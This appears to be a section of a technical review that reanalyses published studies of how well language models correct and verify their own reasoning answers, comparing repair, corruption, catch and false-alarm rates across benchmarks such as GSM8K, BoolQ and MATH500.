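In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and other models could correct their own reasoning. They first repeated earlier experiments that used the answer key to guide correction, then tested the models without it. On 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4 answered 191 correctly at first and 183 after one round of correction without the key.

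Reitich notes that the published totals don't show which answers changed, but they do limit how many could have. There were eight more regressions than repairs, and only nine wrong answers to repair, so the step made between 0 and 9 repairs and between 8 and 17 regressions. The corruption rate was between 4.2% and 8.9%, while the correction rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

Whether the drop is statistically significant depends on the missing split. These are the results of McNemar's test for three of the ten possibilities:

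| Repairs | Regressions | Exact *p* | Mid-*p* |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.077 | 0.049 |
| 9 | 17 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The run with the answer key repaired four of the nine wrong answers, which is a rough guide to how many the run without the key repaired. If the run without the key repaired no more than four, there were 8 to 12 regressions, and the mid-*p* value is below 0.05 for every count in that range. The assumption is plausible, because a model checking itself can miss errors that the key catches. But four out of nine is a small count (the 95% interval for the rate is 19% to 73%), and a second run with the key could have repaired a different number.

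GPT-4 also had little room to improve because its initial accuracy was high. With eight regressions, the smallest number possible, it would have had to correct eight of its nine wrong answers to keep its accuracy from falling.

*Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023) has a much larger count of repairs, on harder problems. GPT-4 was given 2,696 of its own wrong solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset and reached the right final answer for only 217, or 8.0%. It corrected 26.9% of the wrong solutions by GPT-3.5-Turbo and 37.5% of those by LLaMA-2-70B, both weaker models. The paper suggests that GPT-4's own mistakes came from harder questions. All the original solutions were wrong, so the experiment could not measure regressions.

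### Confidence and critique

Yang and colleagues measured both rates for eleven models on six sets of tasks. Their Critique Score is *c*, and their Confidence Level is 1 − *g*.

For tasks with free-form answers, the researchers asked each question several times and followed each answer with a request to correct it. They then counted how many answers stayed correct, went from correct to wrong, went from wrong to correct, or stayed wrong. Open models answered each question ten times. Closed models answered each question three times, on at most 500 questions per dataset. In a check with one model on GSM8K, the estimates stabilized after about three samples.

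For multiple-choice questions, the open models didn't need to generate answers at all. The researchers read the probability of each option directly from the model. They then presented each option in turn as the model's earlier answer and read the probability that it would now choose the right one. To get the correction rate, they weighted the wrong options by how likely the model was to pick them. (The printed formula doesn't divide by the total probability of a wrong answer, which it needs to do to give a conditional rate. One of the published scores, 98.9%, would be almost impossible without that division, so the slip is probably only in the text.)

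The method takes little compute and gives an estimate even for options that the model rarely picks. However, it measures how a model treats an answer letter supplied without any supporting reasoning.

The GSM8K results below show how little a change in accuracy reveals about the two rates:

| Model | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
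| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.0% | 78.1% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Chat | 95.7% | 95.9% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 99% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have nearly the same break-even accuracy. Self-correction raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy because it started below that level, and lowered GPT-4 Turbo's because it started above. Llama3-8B gained the most, even though it changed right answers to wrong ones more than twice as often as GPT-4 Turbo. Qwen2.5-72B almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one and seldom corrected a wrong one.

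The rates for accurate models are based on few errors. With three answers to each of 500 questions, GPT-4 Turbo would have given only about 96 wrong first answers, many of them to the same questions.

To rank models on one scale, Yang and colleagues also propose a Relative Self-correction Score. It places final accuracy between a lower bound of *p*² and an upper bound of 2*p* − *p*², where *p* is initial accuracy. A score of 0.5 means no change in accuracy. The bounds assume that a model keeps at least a fraction *p* of its correct answers. GPT-4 Turbo broke this assumption on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, where its initial accuracy was 85.0% but it kept only 81.7% of its correct answers. The score also depends only on initial and final accuracy, so it can't distinguish a model that changes few answers from one whose many repairs and regressions cancel out.

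#### Prompts that trade one rate for the other

The researchers then tried to improve both rates by changing the prompt for Llama3-8B. The baseline prompt repeated the question. A "confidence" prompt told the model its answer was likely correct and asked it to refine that answer. A "critique" prompt asked "Are you sure?" and told the model to reconsider. The final accuracies for the last two prompts are calculated here from the published rates.

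| Prompt | GSM8K: *c* | GSM8K: *g* | GSM8K: final | BoolQ: *c* | BoolQ: *g* | BoolQ: final |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeat the question | 44.9% | 8.3% | 78.1% | 29.8% | 14.0% | 64.8% |
| Confidence | 32.9% | 6.5% | 75.9% | 8.9% | 3.9% | 63.2% |
| Critique | 47.9% | 22.3% | 69.1% | 62.3% | 45.4% | 57.5% |

The critique prompt lowered accuracy from an initial 71.0% on GSM8K and 62.3% on BoolQ, the yes-or-no reading questions. On GSM8K, it raised the correction rate by 3 percentage points and the corruption rate by 14.

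BoolQ questions have only two possible answers, so any readable change to an answer either corrects it or makes it wrong. The two rates therefore measure how often the model reversed its wrong answers and its right ones. Under the critique prompt, it reversed 62% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right ones, which is weak discrimination for a model that starts out right more often than wrong.

Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Both rates fell when more of the four examples showed a model keeping a right answer, and rose when more showed a model fixing a wrong one. With two of each, the model behaved about as it had with no examples.

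#### What training changed

Yang and colleagues had more success with training. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B (trained it further on example answers) in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning pairs a question with the right answer. Their method also includes an earlier answer, which may be right or wrong, and in either case trains the model to finish with the right one.

| Task | Training | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Correction rate | Corruption rate |
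|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | ordinary | 39.3% | 40.3% | 17.7% | 24.8% |
| | with earlier answers | 36.0% | 44.2% | 18.4% | 10.1% |
| MMLU | ordinary | 48.6% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| | with earlier answers | 51.2% | 55.5% | 24.0% | 14.5% |
| BoolQ | ordinary | 63.6% | 63.8% | 42.8% | 24.2% |
| | with earlier answers | 62.4% | 74.0% | 57.8% | 16.3% |

The method lowered the corruption rate on all three tasks but clearly raised the correction rate only on BoolQ. The correction rate hardly changed on GSM8K and fell on MMLU, so the benefit on those two tasks came mainly from the model learning not to change right answers.

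When every earlier answer in the BoolQ training data was wrong, the model learned to reverse whatever answer it was shown. It corrected 98.9% of wrong answers but kept only 1.3% of right ones. Results on BoolQ were best when about 40% of the earlier answers in the training data were right.

### CorrectBench and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Tie and colleagues compared eleven self-correction methods in the CorrectBench benchmark. For two of them, CoVe and RARR, they also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected wrong answers and how often it made right answers wrong. In CoVe, the model writes questions that check its answer, answers them and revises. RARR searches for outside evidence and edits the answer to agree with it.

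The three tasks were GPQA (difficult science questions), AQUA (mathematics) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The last two columns below were added to the published comparison. They show break-even accuracies, calculated from the rates, and Claude's own accuracies, taken from a different table in the same paper.

| Method | Task | Correction rate | Misjudgment rate | Break-even accuracy | Claude's own initial accuracy |
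|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoVe | GPQA | 31.6% | 8.1% | 79.6% | 32.3% |
| | AQUA | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| | HotpotQA | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| | Overall | 40.8% | 7.5% | 84.5% | |
| RARR | GPQA | 30.7% | 5.5% | 84.8% | 32.3% |
| | AQUA | 49.3% | 4.3% | 92.0% | 81.3% |
| | HotpotQA | 51.3% | 4.5% | 91.9% | 88.3% |
| | Overall | 47.1% | 4.5% | 91.3% | |

Tie and colleagues conclude that the methods correct wrong answers effectively with little misjudgment. The rates support this, but Claude's accuracy on AQUA and HotpotQA is already almost exactly CoVe's break-even accuracy. If the same rates applied to Claude's own answers, CoVe would add about 19 percentage points on GPQA but less than half a point each on AQUA and HotpotQA. RARR would add about 6 points on AQUA and 2 on HotpotQA.

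Those estimates are probably optimistic, because the drafts that Claude corrected came from several models, and models tend to be worse at correcting their own errors than errors from other sources. A modest fall in CoVe's correction rate would turn its small gains on AQUA and HotpotQA into losses.

The paper gives no counts, so the rates have no confidence intervals. If "misjudgment" refers to false alarms rather than correct answers changed to wrong ones, the true corruption rates would be the same or lower, and the break-even accuracies would be the same or higher.

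### Zhang's panel of 29 models

Zhang (September 2026) covers far more models than the other studies here, but with looser control over how each one ran. It reports accuracy before and after revision for 29 open-weight models on three test sets: BoolQ (3,270 questions), GSM8K (1,319 questions), and Corr2Cause (2,246 questions on whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations). Some combinations of model and test set are missing, which leaves 82 settings.

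| Test set | Settings | Accuracy fell | Largest loss (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | −60.9 | +1.7 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | −12.1 | +25.6 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | −41.2 | +27.6 |

Always revising lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 settings. Many of the changes were tiny. On BoolQ, 12 of the 20 losses were under one percentage point, and the median change was a loss of about 0.6 points.

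#### The same correction rate, opposite results

For six settings, Zhang also published the counts needed to calculate both rates.

| Model and test set | Initial accuracy | Repaired | Broken | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Break-even accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 130 | 44 | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
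| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 96 | 40 | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 301 | 50 | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 213 | 49 | 26.5% | 3.4% | 89% | +7.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, tested on different tasks, each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model was more than three times as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, yet its accuracy rose by 25.5 points while the 70B model's fell by 1.1. This happened because the 8B model started with 1,089 wrong answers and only 230 right ones, while the 70B model started with 349 wrong and 2,921 right. The comparison shows the effect of initial accuracy, but because the tasks differed, it doesn't show which model is better at correcting itself.

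#### Why the GSM8K starting points look too low

The large gain for Llama-3.1-8B depends on an initial accuracy of 17.4%, and Tie and colleagues measured the same model at 82%. The same discrepancy appears for every model on GSM8K for which both papers report a result:

| Model | Zhang | Tie and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 90% |
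| Qwen2.5-72B | 41% | 91% |

Differences in the sample of questions can't explain gaps this large, so Zhang's prompts, output limits or answer extraction probably lowered the initial scores. At least one GSM8K run, with a different model, allowed only 256 tokens per answer, which may cut off a worked solution. Many of the 381 repairs may therefore be answers that the model finished or formatted properly on a second try.

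If Llama-3.1-8B started at 82% accuracy and still corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, revision would lower accuracy by about 9 percentage points. A better first prompt would surely change these rates, but the published gain doesn't predict how revision would then affect accuracy.

On Corr2Cause, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B all have an initial accuracy of exactly 84.77%. Most likely, each gave the same answer to every question, and that answer is right 84.77% of the time. If so, a model can appear to correct itself just by giving the more common answer more often. Qwen3-Coder-30B may have done this, since its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, close to 84.77%. Its revision prompt may have encouraged the shift, because Zhang's instruction for the task told models to correct any answer that the premise did not justify. Counts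 of each model's "yes" and "no" answers before and after revision would show whether the models answered this way.

Some of the largest losses need checking too. Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, well below what guessing would give on yes-or-no questions. It must have either reversed most of its right answers or produced output that the parser couldn't read, which Zhang counts as wrong.

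#### Five ways to ask for a revision

In a separate experiment, Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. The neutral instruction was to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two instructions pushed the model to keep its answer, one more strongly than the other, and two pushed it to switch.

All five instructions lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least, and the instructions to switch added more regressions than repairs. This fits the arithmetic of yes-or-no questions, where a model that is right 85% of the time and reverses answers at random will turn a right answer into a wrong one in 85% of its reversals. Pressure to switch raises accuracy only if most of the extra reversals correct wrong answers.

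It is less clear why the instructions to keep the answer did worse than the neutral one. A model that obeyed them completely would have kept every answer and so lost no correct ones. Zhang gives the averages only in a chart without intervals, so the differences among the milder instructions may be noise.

Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off with one model, so there is fairly good evidence that pushing a model to change its answers raises both rates. Neither study found a prompt wording that improved both.

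#### Limits on the records

Zhang acknowledges that item-by-item files remain for only two of the GSM8K settings. Zhang also notes that the tables of transition counts come from different summaries than the accuracy panel, and that the settings don't all use the same prompt, temperature or token limit.

For Llama-3.1-70B on GSM8K, accuracy rises slightly in the main panel, from 35.5% to 36.1%, but falls to about 8.3% in an older diagnostic chart. Zhang couldn't establish whether the two results came from the same run or scoring method, and relies on the main panel. The published intervals treat the chosen run as given, so they don't include uncertainty about which result to use.

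The panel also has no commercial models. It is good evidence that revision can help or harm depending on the setting, and that accuracy alone does not show large opposing changes. However, the evidence is weak for ranking models or predicting a particular model's rate under another prompt. Zhang also tests rules for choosing which answers to revise, but the same gaps in the records affect those results.

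### When the second call gets extra material

A revision call can also receive new text or evidence, and the counts then depend heavily on how good that material is.

#### Worked solutions from another model

When Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral read each other's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, one model's accuracy fell and the other's rose sharply.

| | Llama 3.2 reads Mistral | Mistral reads Llama 3.2 |
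|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy alone | 83.8% | 34.6% |
| Accuracy after reading | 67.4% | 85.2% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32/81 = 39.5% | 263/327 = 80.4% |
| Right answers made wrong | 114/419 = 27.2% | 10/173 = 5.8% |
| Break-even accuracy | 59% | 93% |

Mistral could have achieved most of its gain of more than 50 points by copying Llama's solutions, because its final accuracy is almost the same as Llama's alone. Llama clearly did not copy all of Mistral's solutions, because that would have lowered its accuracy to 34.6%, but it still adopted enough wrong ones to lose 16 points. To separate copying from checking, a log would also need to record whether the other model's solution was right on each problem.

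Running both models in the better order gained 1.4 points over using only the stronger model, Llama, which is the practical comparison for a developer.

#### Programs that already passed their tests

In Reitich's code experiment, Llama 3.2 wrote 960 programs for tasks derived from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of short exercises, and 357 of them worked. Plain revision broke 28 of the working programs (7.8%), and revision with extra material from Mistral broke 100 (28.0%).

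The experiment left out the 603 programs that failed, but its counts show how many of them revision would have to fix to break even. Plain revision would have to fix 28 (4.6%), and revision with the extra material would have to fix 100 (16.6%). The extra material would be worth including only if it led to at least 72 more repairs than plain revision.

#### Speech transcripts

Speech recognition allows a version of the same test with the original recording available. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, an October 2026 study, Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribed recordings and then corrected its own drafts, once from the text alone and once with the audio. The table shows how often it introduced errors into drafts that had none.

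| Recordings | Drafts broken, text only | Drafts broken, with audio | Change in word errors, text only (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 2.78 worse |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 0.38 better |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 0.88 better |

The last column uses word error rate, the usual measure of transcript quality, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. This rate did not clearly change on the two collections of natural speech, so it doesn't show that the model damaged correct drafts. In one medical transcript, the model changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing" when it had no access to the recording.

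The study separates every change in the word error rate into words repaired, words damaged and words inserted. The totals are exact, but they leave out wrong words replaced by other wrong words. The study's "fix-rate" also differs from the fix rate *f* because it counts any transcript that ends with fewer errors, even if some remain.

The prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recording, although the text-only prompt was stricter and included an instruction to leave uncertain fragments alone. Audio doesn't always help. A second model, Voxtral-Small-24B, rarely edited its drafts without audio. With audio, it made more repairs, but damage decreased only on the medical dictation and increased in most of the other comparisons.

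When Gemini corrected transcripts from a separate speech recogniser, audio again reduced the damage and this time also increased the number of repairs. The researchers suggest that the recording gives the model new evidence about another system's draft but little about its own. They present this as a hypothesis because they studied only two models.

### Was it a false alarm or a careless revision?

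These tables don't show why a right answer became wrong. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. It may have flagged only those right answers as errors and reversed each one, or it may have flagged every answer as a possible error, reconsidered them all and usually returned to the same choice. Both would produce the same before-and-after counts, but in the first case the check should flag fewer right answers, and in the second the revision prompt needs work.

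A model may change its answer without judging the first one, especially when the prompt only repeats the question. In the speech study's control, Gemini transcribed the audio again without seeing its draft. On medical dictation, this lowered the word error rate by 2.53 points, compared with 0.79 for correcting the draft with the audio. The new transcription used a different prompt from the original, so the prompt's wording may explain part of the gain.

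A partial record of verdicts can still limit the range of possible counts of flagged wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, Zhang reports that 731 outputs contained the verdict CHANGE, but not how many of those concerned wrong answers. The similar accuracies suggest that these verdicts come from the same run as the transition counts, though Zhang doesn't confirm this. If they do, and if every repair and regression followed a CHANGE verdict, the 731 flags include at least the 44 right answers that the step broke and at most all 230 right answers. That leaves between 501 and 687 flags on wrong answers.

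| Rate | From the before-and-after table alone | With the total number of flags |
|---|---:|---:|
| Catch rate | 35% to 100% | 46% to 63% |
| Fix rate | 35% to 100% | 55% to 76% |
| False-alarm rate | 19% to 100% | 19% to 100% |
| Break rate | 19% to 100% | 19% to 100% |

The total number of flags helps show how the model handled wrong answers, but not how it handled right ones, because there were only 230 right answers and all of them could have been flagged. The model may have flagged 44 right answers and changed every one to a wrong answer, or flagged all 230 and changed about a fifth. Distinguishing between these cases requires a recorded verdict for each item.

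## Studies that score the verifier's verdicts

When a study records a verdict for every answer, readers can calculate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate directly. Several studies of models from 2023 to 2025 recorded these verdicts, but only some also revised the answers the verifier flagged.

### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on four kinds of problem:

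- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match, using a given number of colours.
- **Blocksworld:** plan a series of moves that rearranges blocks into a target arrangement.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** solve planning problems of the same kind in disguised wording, in which an action may have a name such as "succumb".

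Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 propose a solution and a separate call to GPT-4 judge it. If the verdict was "wrong", they added the critique to a history of all earlier attempts and GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they replaced the GPT-4 verifier with a program whose verdicts are always correct. Unlike an oracle verifier, the program needs no answer key because it tests the proposed solution directly, so a deployed system could use it.

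They also scored GPT-4's verdicts separately. They treat a pass as the positive verdict, so their "false negative rate" is the false-alarm rate.

| Task | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Game of 24 | 2,751/3,071 = 89.6% | 213/1,029 = 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 357/382 = 93.5% | 113/118 = 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 281/345 = 81.4% | 24/155 = 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 395/397 = 99.5% | 100/103 = 97.1% |

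The high catch rates for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld mean little, because GPT-4 flagged nearly everything. In Mystery Blocksworld it passed only five of 500 solutions. In graph colouring it flagged correct solutions slightly more often than wrong ones, and its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, less than the 76.4% it would have scored by flagging every solution.

The two versions of Blocksworld follow the same rules of planning, yet disguising the words raised the false-alarm rate from 15.5% to 97.1%. This suggests that GPT-4 was relying on familiar wording more than on tracing the effect of each move. (The paper gives the accuracy of the ordinary Blocksworld verdicts as 359 out of 500, but its own error counts imply 412.)

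These rates may not apply exactly to GPT-4's own answers. In Mystery Blocksworld, 21% of the verdicts were on correct solutions, but GPT-4 solved only 4% of the problems on its first try. The judged solutions therefore probably include some that the researchers constructed.

#### Why self-checking lowered accuracy

The next table shows the percentage of 100 problems solved under each arrangement. The last column is blind resampling, as in Verma's tests, with the program deciding when to stop.

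| Task | First answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program replies "wrong" | Program names first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Stechly and colleagues also scored the loop as though it had stopped after each round. Accuracy rose steadily towards a ceiling when the program was the verifier, but generally fell over the rounds when GPT-4 was.

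With 100 problems per task, only the loss on graph colouring is clearly larger than chance would produce, although the paper describes a collapse in most domains. If the self-checking run started from the same first answers, at least 14 of the 16 colourings that were right at first ended up wrong, a corruption rate of at least 87.5%. At most 2 of the 84 wrong colourings were fixed, a correction rate of at most 2.4%.

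Stechly and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to false alarms. GPT-4 rejected most of the valid solutions, and the loop then timed out on later, worse colourings. The false alarms were necessary for this result but can't fully explain it. If a verifier flagged colourings at random and the model replaced each flagged one with a fresh attempt, accuracy would stay at about 16%, because the replacements would be as good as the originals. For accuracy to fall to 2%, the revised colourings had to be much worse than fresh ones.

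The critiques are a likely cause, because GPT-4's comments on colourings often cited connections that didn't exist and missed the real conflict. A history of failed attempts did little harm when the feedback was true. When the program said only "wrong", there were 38 solutions, compared with 40 from fresh attempts.

In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated that an expression equals 24 and still flagged it as wrong. Among expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% but passed only 79.1%. The chance of accepting a wrong expression as final also grows with the number of rounds. If each wrong expression has a 10.4% chance of passing, and the verdicts are independent, GPT-4 has only a 19% chance of rejecting 15 wrong expressions in a row.

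The paper concludes that the amount of detail in the program's feedback makes little difference. That fits three of the tasks but not Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the number of solved problems from 60 to 87. Knowing which step of a plan fails seems to help GPT-4 repair it.

### Models trained to check themselves

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* trained models to run the whole check-and-revise loop within one response. To create training examples, the researchers showed a model one of its own solutions next to a correct one and asked it to explain any error. They then trained the model to produce the explanation without seeing the correct solution. Giving correct and incorrect solutions roughly equal weight made the verdicts more accurate. A second training stage rewarded the model for each correct solution and each correct verdict.

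The results below are for MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. In the paper's confusion matrices, the rows show whether the answer is actually correct and the columns show the verdict. Adding up the correct verdicts gives the accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper, which confirms this reading.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial accuracy | 59.0% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
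| Catch rate | 135/205 = 66% | 15/115 = 13% | 24/111 = 22% |
| False-alarm rate | 29/295 = 9.8% | 0/385 = 0% | 4/389 = 1.0% |
| Accuracy of verdicts | 80.2% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Wrong answers repaired, of those revised | 18/79 | 5/8 | 1/20 |
| Right answers broken, of those revised | 8/29 | 3/10 | 1/4 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | +2.0 | +0.4 | 0.0 |

All three models gave the right verdict about 80% of the time, but the 8B model caught two thirds of its errors while Llama-3.1-70B caught only about one in eight. The 70B model still scored well because 77.0% of its answers were right, so approving every answer would have given it a verdict accuracy of 77.0%. The training may have encouraged it to approve wrong answers, since a model that is usually right earns most of the reward for verdicts by approving everything.

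The catch rate limits how much revision can add. A perfect reviser could repair only 15 of Llama-3.1-70B's answers, a gain of 3 percentage points, but 135 of the 8B model's, a gain of 27 points. Developers should therefore start with the verifier for the 70B model and the reviser for the 8B model.

#### Flags without revisions

The 8B model flagged 135 wrong answers but retried only 79 of them. It repaired 18, which is 23% of those it retried and 13% of those it flagged. The 13% is the fix rate of the system as it ran. If the model had retried the other 56 with the same 23% success rate, it would have repaired about 13 more, and the gain would have been 4.6 points instead of 2.0.

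The paper doesn't explain the missing attempts. The same model retried 11 of the 22 wrong answers it flagged on the harder AMC23 competition problems, and 7 of 29 on AIME24, which is harder still. It retried every right answer it flagged on all three sets. Responses that hit the 6,144-token limit would produce this pattern, because harder problems need longer solutions.

The counts for Llama-3.1-70B are inconsistent. Its confusion matrix shows that it flagged no right answers, but the table of second attempts includes ten right answers that it revised and three that it broke. The two tables may come from different runs, or the model may have continued after a verdict that the parser read as a pass. Its fix rate and break rate are therefore too uncertain to use.

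#### Better first answers

Most of the improvement from this training was in the models' first answers. The 8B model's score rose 8.8 points, from 52.2% to 61.0%. Better first answers accounted for 6.8 of those points and second attempts for the other 2.0. The second attempts corrected 18 wrong answers and spoiled 8 right ones, a net gain that falls just short of significance (mid-*p* = 0.052). For Llama-3.1-70B, better first answers supplied 11.2 of the 11.6 points gained.

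The researchers also gave the untrained models a prompt saying that their solution might contain an error. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by about 12 points for both Llama-3.1 models, barely changed for Llama-3.3-70B and rose by 3 to 5 points for two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. The 8B Llama model fell from 52.2% to 39.4%, so it changed at least 64 of its 261 right answers to wrong ones, a corruption rate of at least 25%. When the answer key was used to decide when to revise, its accuracy rose to only 57.0%, so revision fixed about 10% of its wrong answers. That figure is approximate because the runs may not share the same first answers. For a different model on AIME24, accuracy fell from 60% to 30% with the key, which can't happen if using the key prevents changes to answers that were right at first.

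The paper's notation for changes between turns follows SCoRe, a method published by Kumar and colleagues in 2024. They found that models typically fail to learn self-correction by imitating examples but can improve at it through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 64.4% on MATH500 with SCoRe, compared with 54.9% for the ordinary model with four worked examples in its prompt. These scores don't show how much of the difference came from better first answers and how much from better corrections, either.

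#### Solving again or checking another way

Ma and colleagues compared two styles of self-verification in their S²R models. In "problem-solving" verification, the model solves the problem again and compares the two answers. In "confirmative" verification, it tests the answer some other way, such as by working backwards from it. The rates below are for first answers on MATH500.

| Model | Style | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
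|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | problem-solving | 67% | 13% |
| | confirmative | 78% | 23% |
| Qwen2-7B | problem-solving | 67% | 10% |
| | confirmative | 70% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | problem-solving | 57% | 9% |
| | confirmative | 68% | 17% |

Confirmative verification caught more errors with every model and also raised more false alarms. Ma and colleagues preferred it, because a model that solves the problem again is likely to repeat its mistake and approve it. They link this to earlier evidence that models struggle to identify their own errors. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues had tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it in 2023, and summed up the result in their title, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them!*

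The accuracy equation shows when the extra catches outweigh the extra false alarms. Qwen2-7B's catch rate rose by 2.7 points and its false alarm rate by 14.1 points. At an initial accuracy of 60%, this change raises final accuracy only if the fix rate is nearly eight times the break rate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at an initial accuracy of 80%, the fix rate would have to be about three times the break rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, at 50%, it could be slightly lower than the break rate. The best style therefore depends on the model, but Ma and colleagues used the confirmative style in all their main experiments.

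Ma and colleagues also report overall accuracy, which covers every verdict in a response. For Llama-3.1-8B with confirmative verification, it is 65.7%. On first answers alone, the model correctly judged 77% of the right ones and 78% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts on later attempts were probably much less reliable.

When asked to verify an answer, models often solve the problem again, even when told not to. Ma and colleagues asked four larger models to verify answers and counted how many of 100 verifications were confirmative, meaning that they checked the answer without solving the problem again. The counts ranged from 26 to 37 without a special instruction and rose only to between 44 and 61 when the prompt asked the models not to solve the problem.

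After the initial training, Ma and colleagues applied two kinds of reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding every solution and verdict improved overall verdict accuracy the most. Rewarding only the final solution consistently raised both the share of errors the model flagged and the share of answers it passed that were correct. Both methods raised the correction rate and lowered the corruption rate.

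Final accuracy on MATH500 rose from 81.6% to 83.4% with the first kind of reward and to 84.4% with the second. Much of the earlier rise, from the original model's 51.0% to 81.6%, wasn't specific to self-checking, since the same model reached 80.2% after ordinary training on a similar number of long worked solutions from another model.

### Hard problems and convincing errors

The trained 8B model raised false alarms on 9.8% of its right answers on MATH500, but on the 30 problems of AIME24 it flagged every answer, including the only right one. A single right answer is weak evidence, but *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found the same tendency. In it, 15 models judged one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

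Each model answered every problem 64 times. Zhou and colleagues then chose eight of those answers for judging, four right and four wrong where possible. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it on average. An unreadable verdict counted as half a pass and half a flag, which pulls both rates towards 50%.

#### Difficulty raises the false-alarm rate

Verifiers passed more right answers as the problems became easier, so the false-alarm rate fell. The catch rate had no consistent relationship with difficulty.

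Case studies suggest that many verifiers solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, two people have identical bags of five coloured balls. The first moves a random ball to the second's bag, and the second then moves one back. A small model correctly found that the bags end up the same with probability 1/3. GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

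If a verifier works this way, its two error rates have different causes. It raises a false alarm when its own solution is wrong, which happens more often on hard problems. It misses an error only when its own solution contains the same wrong answer. As a formula,

*a* = 1 − *v* and *h* = 1 − *m*,

where *v* is the verifier's chance of solving a problem whose first answer was right, and *m* is its chance of repeating the error in a wrong first answer.

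This explains why verifiers did worse than guessing on the hardest reasoning problems. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, so it flags every right answer. When the first answer is wrong, the verifier picks the same wrong option half the time, so it catches half the errors. Averaging its accuracy on right answers (0%) and wrong answers (50%) gives 25%, compared with 50% for random verdicts. With ten options, two wrong answers rarely match, so the catch rate rises to 89% and the average to 44%.

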